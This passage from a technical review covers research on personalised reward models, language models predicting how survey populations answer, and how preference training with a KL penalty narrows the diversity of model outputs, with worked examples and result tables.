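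The gain was slightly larger on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where 40 annotators had each made thousands of judgements. Cai and colleagues limited the training data to 100 judgements per annotator. The single score reached 67.8%, and Meta Reward Modeling reached 68.8% with the older model and 69.6% with the newer one. These improvements are much smaller than those PReF showed on simulated users, whose preferences GPT-4o derived from a short list of traits or a written profile. Tests on simulated users are useful for checking that a method works, but they probably overestimate how much it will gain with real people.

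Averages can also hide users whom a method serves badly. For the tenth of new PRISM users on whom Meta Reward Modeling did worst, accuracy was 37.9%, which is below chance. It was 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. Cai and colleagues treat such users as harder to learn and give them extra weight in training. But much of the pattern could be due to chance. PRISM participants made a median of 19 comparisons, so testing on half leaves about ten each. If every user were equally predictable, with a 65% chance of a correct prediction on each of ten comparisons, chance alone would produce averages of 37%, 44% and 53% for the same three groups. Identifying users whom the model predicts poorly would take many more test judgements from each.

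*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) reports a clearer failure. In one task, a language model writes several versions of a product review in a user's style, and a reward model picks one. A version's true score is its word overlap with the review the user actually wrote. Zhang and He trained a separate reward model for each user by adapting a 1.5B language model, and compared these with a shared model trained on all users' data.

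The separate models were slightly better on average, with a correlation of 0.43 between their scores and the true ones, against 0.40 for the shared model. But for five of the 20 users, the separate model gave nearly the same score to every version, which made it almost useless for choosing between them. The shared model did this for no one and selected better reviews overall. The sample was small, and it consisted of the users with the longest histories, so the problem could well be worse for typical users.

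The shared model is not always the safer choice. On the task of writing titles for scholarly papers, its selections were no better than random because its scores ran in the wrong direction on 46% of prompts, compared with 37% for the separate models.

Zhang and He reduce both problems by having each user's model predict a mean μ and a variance s² for the true score t of a text. The loss is

½ log s² + (t − μ)² / (2s²).

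The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean μ is (μ − t)/s², where t is the actual score and s² is the predicted variance. When a text's score is hard to predict, the model can raise s², which weakens that text's influence on μ. An ordinary model would instead fall back on the average score for every text. Across five writing tasks, the model that predicts variance was the only reward model whose selections improved steadily as the number of versions grew to 30. The method resembles distributional preference learning, but it uses the variance to represent uncertainty about one person's judgements rather than disagreement between people.

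### Personal or aggregated preferences

The most general argument for personalisation is that the average user may not exist. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models trained on pooled judgements satisfy everyone only partly. The problem grows with the number of ways people differ. If 70% of people are in the majority on each of five independent questions of taste, such as formality or level of detail, an answer that follows the majority on all five would fully suit only 17% of people.

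Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result showing that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She offers it as motivation, not proof, because reward models work in a different setting, where they fit numerical scores to choices. But in both settings, any way of combining conflicting preferences favours some people over others. In practice, a few thousand annotators make that choice for far more users, many from countries and cultures that the annotators don't represent.

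Her boldest claim is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement: it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That would be true if the model had accurate information about each user, but the measurements so far show that a model with poor information can do harm. On PRISM, one of the personalised methods Cai and colleagues tested was almost three points less accurate than the single score, and the five users with near-constant scores would have been better off with the shared model. A developer could avoid much of this harm by starting everyone from the shared preferences and moving away only as a user's own choices accumulate, roughly as Meta Reward Modeling does.

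The paper considers the objections that personalisation will not scale, that it erodes shared standards, and that it makes manipulation easier. The experiments largely answer the storage part of the first objection, since a few weights per user take little space. Collecting suitable data is harder, because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers and few open datasets have this overlap. Every method also needs some choices from each new user, and those choices can go out of date. One PRISM participant analysed in the P-GenRM paper wanted concrete suggestions when asking about music but gave more weight to openness and nuance when asking about moral responsibility, so three choices about music would be a poor guide to the second conversation. Cai and colleagues list changing preferences as an open problem, because existing datasets record each person at a single point in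 time.

The other objections apply even if a model learns each person's preferences perfectly. A model that has learned what someone likes to hear can reinforce their mistakes, narrow the views they encounter, or manipulate them. Storing individual preferences also creates a privacy risk. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, in which models adapt to legitimate differences such as style and level of detail but keep the same safety limits for everyone. Someone still has to set those limits, and must choose a single rule even though people's preferences about them conflict.

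## Predicting how a population answers

A developer who sets one rule for everyone would benefit from knowing how opinion on it is divided. A language model may already be able to predict this to some extent, because its training text includes many people's writing about politics, religion and money. Researchers test this by having a model predict a response distribution, the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question, and comparing the prediction with real people's answers.

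### How SimBench scores a prediction

In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) put 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format and tested 45 models on them. The models whose size is known had between 0.5B and 405B parameters. The datasets include opinion surveys from Europe, Africa and Latin America, personality questionnaires, choices between gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about everyone who took part in a study, and the other has 6,343 about people who share one characteristic, such as an age bracket or a religion.

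The error measure is total variation distance (TVD). If P is the real distribution and Q the predicted one,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over answers of |P's share − Q's share|.

This is the share of people the prediction assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if the predicted and actual distributions have no answer in common.

One item, from the European Social Survey, is about a government that disagrees with what most people think is best for the country. Respondents say whether it is best for democracy if the government changes its policies, sticks to them, or decides according to the circumstances. Suppose the real shares are 60%, 25% and 15% (invented figures), and a model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, so the TVD is 0.10. A uniform guess, which gives each answer a third, has a TVD of 0.267. The model's score is

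100 × (1 − 0.10 / 0.267) ≈ 63.

A score of 100 means a perfect match, 0 means the prediction is only as accurate as the uniform guess, and a negative score means it is less accurate. Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset, because its error on a single question is zero when people split evenly. If that average were 0.30, the example would score 67.

### What size adds

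The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Its average TVD was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess, so it still assigned about 19% of people to the wrong answer. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All 45 date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current models, but the differences between sizes are more useful.

| Model family | 7–8B | 12–14B | 27–32B | 70–72B | 405B |
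|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 13.3 | |
| Qwen2.5, post-trained | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 | |
| Llama 3.1, base | 4.1 | | | 1.2 | |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | −0.2 | | | 16.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3, base | | 7.7 | 5.5 | | |
| Gemma 3, post-trained | | 18.6 | 18.3 | | |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the parameters adds about the same number of points. The post-trained Llama models fit this pattern, gaining about 5.3 points per doubling from 8B to 70B and 4.7 from 70B to 405B. At the second rate, a model would need to be about a hundred times as large as the 405B one to score 60. Qwen2.5 fits less well, since it gains 14 points from 7B to 14B but only 7 from the fivefold increase to 72B. The two post-trained Gemma models do not differ significantly.

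Base models gain much less from size than post-trained models. Between 7B and 72B, the Qwen base models improve by 5 points and the post-trained ones by 21. The 70B Llama base model scores lower than the 8B one, although this may be partly due to compression. The 70B base models ran with 4-bit weights, and compressing a post-trained 8B Llama model to 4 bits raised its TVD by 0.01, a loss of about three points.

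A larger problem with comparing base and post-trained models is that the researchers queried them differently. They gave base models the question as if to a member of the group and measured the probability that each answer letter came next. They asked post-trained models to write out an estimate of the percentage of the group that would choose each option. When they used answer-letter probabilities for post-trained models too, the scores dropped sharply, often to far below zero. The steep trend in the table therefore shows how well post-trained models can estimate the division of opinion, but not that their own answers vary as people's do.

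Larger models probably state these shares better because they know more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.71 for popularity on Chatbot Arena and 0.48 for competition mathematics. With so few models, the 95% interval for the Arena figure runs from about 0.01 to 0.94, so the ranking of the three correlations is uncertain.

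More reasoning at answer time did not consistently improve scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when prompted to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini gained 0.3 and 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational to match people who often answer by rule of thumb, but they did not test this.

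Accuracy also depended on the subject of the question. Models did best on surveys of stated opinions and worse on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even the best models were often less accurate than a uniform guess on questions about belief in conspiracies, willingness to manipulate others, and how funny people find a joke.

### Predicting a specific group

Models scored lower when they had to predict the answers of a specific group instead of the whole population. Hu and colleagues tested five of the strongest models on the same questions for both tasks, and all five scores fell, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The size of the drop depended heavily on what defined the group.

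| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers selected questions on which groups differ most, so the drops on ordinary questions are probably smaller. They also described each group by only one characteristic, because few surveys include enough people who share several. The results therefore don't cover groups such as young religious women.

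Larger models were also better at predicting how specific groups answer. From 14B to 72B, the average TVD of the post-trained Qwen models fell from 0.247 to 0.229 on whole populations and from 0.270 to 0.246 on specific groups, which are modest improvements for five times as many parameters.

A model can score lower on groups than on the population either because it ignores the differences between groups or because it exaggerates them. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second would answer yes. A model that predicts 50% for both groups is exactly right about the population, but its TVD for each group is 0.30. A model that predicts 100% for the first group and 0% for the second is also right about the population, but its TVD for each group is 0.20.

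### Post-training and divided opinion

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how divided people were. They measured division by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly over all the answers. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that. For a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where post-training made predictions worse.

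The correlation between the benefit and human entropy was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over bins of questions, which hide most of the variation between individual questions. Entropy, model choice and dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in error in a regression on individual predictions.

Part of the pattern would appear even if the base models' predictions contained no information about opinion. Suppose a base model always predicts an even split between two answers, and its post-trained version always gives the more popular answer 80%. If people split 95 to 5, the base model's TVD is 0.45 and the post-trained model's is 0.15. If they split 55 to 45, the TVDs are 0.05 and 0.25. The base model is more accurate on the divided question only because the actual split happens to be close to its fixed guess. Most base models in SimBench scored between 0 and 16, not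 far from a uniform guess, so their advantage on divided questions is weak evidence that they represent disagreement well.

Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of post-training's effect on the score comes from narrower predictions. They fitted one equation for how post-training changes the entropy of a model's predictions and another for how post-training and entropy affect the score. Post-training lowered entropy by about 0.11, and each unit of entropy corresponded to 15.6 points, so narrower predictions lowered the score by 1.74 points (the indirect effect). Everything else that changed raised it by 6.46 points (the direct effect), for a total gain of 4.72 points.

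The researchers attribute the direct effect to better instruction-following. But it also includes the effect of changing how they queried the models, because the query method depended on the model type. The split into two effects also assumes that no uncontrolled factor influences both a model's entropy and its score.

The difference in querying does not affect the scores for OLMo 2, an open model family with published versions from each stage of training, because the last three rows of this table all come from written percentages.

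| Stage of OLMo 2 | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After instruction tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After preference training | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Preference training (here, Direct Preference Optimization) raised the score by 30 points at 13B and by more than 8 at 32B, but lowered it by 8 at 7B. So it doesn't always damage a model's ability to state how opinion is divided. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish that larger models benefit in general, and the 13B model's very low score after instruction tuning could be a quirk of that version.

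### Stronger models, narrower populations

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the size trend. The researchers built Chiron, a model trained to predict human answers, and compared it with four general models by simulating 15 published experiments from psychology and management research. Each model generated answers for about 4,300 individual participants across 45 experimental conditions. The researchers then checked whether the simulated participants reacted to the conditions as the real ones had.

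They measured each effect by Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the average answers in two conditions) / (standard deviation within conditions).

GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash predicted a population's answers less accurately than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a weaker open model with 35B parameters. Across 25 effects, Qwen's average error in effect size (d) was 0.798, while the three stronger models' average errors ranged from 1.254 to 3.895. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as a large effect. The stronger models also made larger errors in the averages and standard deviations of the answers.

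A model can make an error this large even when its averages are right. Suppose real participants give an average rating of 4.0 in one condition and 4.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so d is 0.4. If a model gets both averages right but its simulated participants have a standard deviation of only 0.25, d becomes 2.0. In one experiment, each of the three stronger models gave answers with no variation in a pair of conditions.

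Simulated participants who are too similar also make chance differences look like real effects. The four general models reproduced between two and five of the human experiment's non-significant results, while Chiron reproduced 14.

Ye and colleagues blame post-training, which they say reduces variation by rewarding typical and socially desirable answers. This is plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it because the four models come from different developers and differ in architecture and training data as well as in post-training. The paper calls Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the base model because Chiron started from it, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may have had post-training of its own. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since it orders the models by general capability.

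On another test in the same paper, however, the three stronger models did slightly better than Qwen. Models read some of a person's questionnaire answers or writings and predicted that person's other answers. The stronger models averaged between 39.3% and 41.8% accuracy over 29 subjects, compared with 38.2% for Qwen. This test requires one best guess for each answer, so a lack of variation doesn't lower a model's score.

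### Stating a distribution and producing one

Post-trained models in SimBench stated what share of a group would give each answer, while models in Ye and colleagues' Chiron simulations had to produce those shares through many separate answers, so a model could do well at the first task but badly at the second.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used both tasks with the same models and questions. They took 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. They described real respondents to four chat models by characteristics such as age, sex and education. In one prompt they asked for the respondent's answer, and in the other for the probability of each possible answer. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' overall distribution and the human one, where 0 means identical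 and higher is worse.

| Model | US survey, one answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, one answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |

The 8B model came closest to the human distribution on both surveys when it gave single answers, but was the furthest away on both when it stated probabilities. This reversal is less certain than it looks in the table, because the scores exclude probability answers in an unusable format, which made up 57% of the 8B model's answers on the US survey and 85% on the world survey. Claude Haiku's scores also exclude 40% of its probability answers on the world survey. Every model still did much better when it stated probabilities than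 when it gave single answers.

With the single-answer prompt, a well-informed model's predictions can understate disagreement. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile choose answer A and the rest choose B, and a model estimates this split exactly. If it has to predict one such person's answer, it will be right most often if it always predicts A. For 100 such people, it would then predict 100 votes for A and none for B. A smaller, less certain model may vary its answers more and so come closer to the real split, even though its estimate of the split is no better.

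The difference in task therefore best explains most of the conflict between SimBench and Chiron's tests. Larger models state the shares more accurately, but they don't reliably produce more varied answers. Post-training probably narrows the answers further, since preference training rewards the best-liked answer. SimBench offers some indirect support for this. Its post-trained models often scored far below zero on answer-letter probabilities, which determine how often a model would pick each answer if asked repeatedly, while base models did reasonably well. The support is indirect because these scores measure accuracy, not variety.

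### Individuals and exaggerated groups

The models predicted aggregate shares well but did not predict individuals' answers well. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among survey respondents with similar characteristics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on others. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only equalled this, and the 8B Llama model reached 49.6%. A logistic regression on the same characteristics reached 62.2%. On the world survey, where many questions have ten possible answers, the table reached 38.8%, while the models' single answers were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time.

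These baselines have an advantage because they use thousands of human answers to the question they predict, and the language models were given none. The comparison shows that a language model adds little where such answers exist. For a new question, which has no answers yet, a model that comes close to the baselines' accuracy could still be useful. None of the methods can be very accurate, because people with the same age, sex and education often disagree. The personalised reward models in the previous section avoid this limit by using a person's own earlier choices.

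The models also made groups look more different than they are. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the variation in answers that a characteristic explains, which is 0% if it reveals nothing about a person's answer and 100% if it determines the answer. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but between 60% and 69% in the models' answers. They explain 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Among people, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

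More capable models exaggerated more. When the models gave single answers, the median excess was larger for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B on both surveys (0.051 versus 0.026 in the US, and 0.136 versus 0.030 worldwide), and larger for Claude Sonnet than for Claude Haiku. Picking the most likely answer explains some of this. If 51% of one group and 49% of another choose A, always picking the majority's answer turns a two-point difference into a complete split. But Claude Sonnet still exaggerated more than Claude Haiku when the models gave probabilities, with a median excess of about 0.10 versus 0.06 on both surveys.

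This is compatible with the improvement on specific groups in SimBench, because a larger model can predict each group's answers more accurately while predicting the difference between groups less accurately. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a policy. A small model predicts 70% for both, so its average error is 20 points. A larger model predicts 65% and 35%, which halves the average error, but its predicted gap between the groups is 30 points when the true gap is 10.

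Someone who uses such predictions to decide which group to address could easily pick the wrong one. Claude Sonnet's single answers misidentified the most extreme group in 50% of cases on the US survey and 72% on the world survey. The predictions also changed with the order of the answer options, which should not matter. Reversing the order changed about 10% of the two Claude models' single answers on the US survey, whereas running the same prompt again changed between 1% and 3%.

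### Training on survey answers

A developer can also train a model directly on response distributions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled SubPOP, which has 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question, it gives the answers of subpopulations defined by traits such as region, income or ideology, about 70,000 distributions in all. The model receives the question and a description of the group. With p for the group's real share on an answer and q for the model's probability, the loss is

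loss = the sum over answers of p × log(p / q).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only if the model reproduces every share, and it grows quickly if the model gives a common answer too little probability.

The researchers tested the models on 22 subpopulations, using other Pew questions and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which was not in the training data. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. If most people say "somewhat likely", predicting "very likely" counts as a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely".

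| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

A uniform guess has an error of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the others. Resampling the real respondents gives an error of about 0.03, which is roughly the best any model could achieve.

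Fine-tuning reduced the error far more than increasing model size did. After fine-tuning, the weakest 7B model was more accurate on both tests than the 70B model without fine-tuning. The gap between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B on the Pew questions shrank from 0.035 to 0.012, and Mistral 7B almost matched the 70B model. The 70B model's advantage was clearer on the General Social Survey, so size may help more when the questions come from an unfamiliar source. The 70B model also belongs to a newer generation, so comparing Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B better isolates the effect of size. After fine-tuning, the 13B model's advantage was only 0.004 on one test and 0.008 on the other. All the models were fine-tuned on the same dataset, so these results don't show how the gain depends on the amount of survey data.

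Without fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt mattered more than model size. The "before" columns come from a prompt that describes the group through a question and its answer. When Suh and colleagues instead told the 70B model to answer as if it belonged to the group, its error on the Pew questions rose from 0.138 to 0.209, worse than a uniform guess. With that wording, error increased with size across the three Llama models, from 0.195 to 0.207 to 0.209.

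Training on individual choices can also help. SimBench includes Minitaur (8B) and Centaur (70B), two Llama 3.1 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. The smaller model, Minitaur, scored higher, with 14.5 compared with 4.1 for its base model. Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model. Hu and colleagues queried all four models in the same way. Both fine-tuned models did better on questions where people disagreed more, unlike the ordinary post-trained models.

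Chiron's training targets how much a model's answers vary. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues constructed artificial participants whose averages and standard deviations match the published ones. The same prompt appears in training with many different answers, so the model must spread its probability across them to fit them all. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way reduced the average error in d from 0.798 to 0.224 without making the model larger. Chiron and the general models received different prompts, which may account for some of the gain. The 15 test experiments were not used in training but come from the same collection as the 63 training experiments, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

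## From reward to behaviour, and why answers narrow

Chiron and the models fine-tuned on SubPOP learned directly from how people's answers vary. Ordinary preference training uses a reward score instead, and training on that score can remove a division of opinion from the model's answers even if the score reflects it exactly.

### What the penalty does to a 60/40 split

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) the probability that the starting model gives it. In reinforcement learning, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

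sum over answers of π(y) r(y) − β × sum over answers of π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, and β sets how much it counts. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

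β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when this divergence is at its minimum of zero. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

If 60% of people prefer A to B, an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the best policy's odds of giving A over B are e^(0.405/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the best policy gives A, for this split and for a narrower one.

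| β | 60% prefer A | 51% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this as raising the population's shares to the power 1/β, typically the 10th or 100th power. Without any penalty, the best policy would always give A, even if A led by only 51 to 49. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is what pushes answers to narrow. The penalty only limits this effect.

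*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same kind of optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. That is true, but the remaining probability can be small. At β = 0.1, B keeps 1.7%, so if ten people ask the question, there is only a 16% chance that any of them sees B.

Setting β to 1 preserves the split between two answers, but not always among three. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, the fitted scores were about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the policy gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although most people rank A first and nobody ranks C first. Lowering β to 0.1 narrows the policy towards B, the Borda winner, which it then gives 96% of the time.

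### What model size could still change

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. A larger reward model may estimate the scores better, but the scores in the 60/40 example are already exact. Model size could still affect the starting probabilities and how close the trained policy gets to π*.

The formula assumes that the policy can take on any set of probabilities, which a real network can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens then, for tasks where an answer is either valid or not. Of the policies the network can reach, training favours the one with the lowest value of

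(KL divergence from the starting model) − (share of valid answers) / β.

Suppose policy P gives many different valid answers, but 2% of its answers are invalid, and its divergence is 1. Policy Q repeats a single valid answer, with a divergence of 5. Lower scores are better. At β = 0.1, P scores −8.8 and Q scores −5, so P is better. At β = 0.001, P scores −979 and Q scores −995, so training favours Q. A larger model might manage P's range of answers without the invalid ones, and would then gain nothing by repeating itself. This is a theoretical possibility for tasks with checkable answers, and it would need to be tested separately on preferences.

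### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

The starting model can also distort the result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, while 60% of people prefer A. At β = 1, the best policy gives A only 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives A 87% of the time. Setting β to about 0.16 would make it give A 60% of the time, but every prompt would need a different value.

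Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, when the policy virtually ignores the minority's preference. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and the older OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model usually gave one answer in each pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If that number averages 0.5, ten more tokens make an answer about 1,000 times less likely. But these are probabilities of exact texts, and a model can express the same opinion in many different texts, so a low probability for one answer does not show that its opinion is rare.

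Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely:

sum over answers of π(y) r(y) − sum over answers of π(y) log π(y).

This is the original objective with β = 1 and a starting model that gives every text the same probability, so the best policy is proportional to e^(r(y)). But the bonus also rewards spreading probability over nonsense, which makes up nearly all possible strings of tokens. With OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

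The revised method brought the policy's preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's, reducing the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The models come from different families, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about the effect of size. The measure also uses the reward model as the target, so in the three-answer example a policy with a perfect score would still give C 11% of the time.

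### Lost views or longer answers

Answers can become more similar without views disappearing. Lake and colleagues argued in 2024 that aligned models mostly drop unhelpful material and combine the rest into one longer answer. On their contested yes-or-no questions, answers averaged 37 words from Llama 2 7B and 412 from its chat version, while the overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Length alone doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and overlapped even more, at 0.45.

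To see what was missing, the researchers sampled five base-model answers to each of 50 open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated each answer's helpfulness and how fully the chat version's answer covered its content. The base answers that were covered least tended to be the least helpful. Lake and colleagues also found that examples and hints in the prompt could make a base model write much like the chat models, so post-training had apparently selected from what the base model could already write.

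GPT-4 is a post-trained model, and it may have marked down a blunt statement of an unpopular view as unhelpful. Gathering several views into one response also works only when the answers can be combined. An essay on car-free streets can include several positions, but a person who asks for a poem or a dog's name gets a single answer.

In a test on newer models, much of the narrowing happened before preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and Tülu 3 (8B and 70B) after each stage of post-training. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured the average similarity of the answers to each query, with 1 as the maximum. After instruction tuning, most queries scored above 0.7. Direct Preference Optimization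 and the reinforcement learning that followed raised the average only modestly. The pattern was the same at both sizes in each family.

Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model used one image most often for each, though none of those images appeared in the fine-tuning data. Adding a single metaphor with the most common image to that data raised the image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model used an implausible image for time only after five to seven copies were added.

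These results suggest that many of the favourites come from pre-training and that instruction tuning brings them out. Preference training then starts from a π₀ that is already narrow, and the policy formula carries that narrowness into the trained policy. But the results concern metaphors, which are very different from political or religious opinions, and a different preference-training recipe could narrow answers more than these two did.

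### Variety within one model

Variety can mean that a single model gives different answers or that models differ from one another. If two models each answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, each model's answers vary, but the models do not differ. If one model always answers A and the other always answers B, neither model's answers vary, but the models differ as much as possible.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a single model's answers to the same prompt vary. It sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation, and counted how many were distinct. Two answers were distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A classifier made these judgements and agreed with human labels 79% of the time. The benchmark also reports a utility score out of 10, which counts the quality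 of each new answer, gives nothing for repeats, and weights each further answer 0.8 times as much as the one before.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 | 3.4 |

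Larger models mostly gave fewer distinct answers, but the decline wasn't steady. Most of the drop in the Gemma family came between 2B and 9B, and the 405B Llama model varied more than the 70B one. The Llama models also differ in post-training, since they come from three releases. GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct answers than its smaller version, 2.88 compared with 2.65. Some of the small models' variety is of little use, as the 1B model's low utility shows.

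Eight of the researchers wrote their own answers to 100 of the prompts, and these varied more than most models' answers. All eight worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group's answers would probably have varied more. The models are from 2024, but newer ones still differ in training in ways that complicate the comparison. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by meaning. The Qwen3 14B base model averaged 9.3 groups and its post-trained version 3.6, while post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B averaged 7.3 and 7.9. The post-trained 14B model's answers varied least, but with one model per family, this could reflect Qwen's training recipe as easily as its size.

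Base models also produce less diverse text than they were trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), continuations by OLMo 3 7B were 12% less diverse than the training text when the model sampled each token from its full probability distribution, and 33% less diverse when it always picked the most likely token. The gap was also substantial for Pythia at both 2.8B and 6.9B, so a moderate increase in size doesn't remove it.

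### Similarity between models

Switching from a repetitive model to another helps only if the second model gives different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended queries and found that the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". The 25 models were the largest or strongest in their families, so the comparison doesn't show whether similarity changes with model size.

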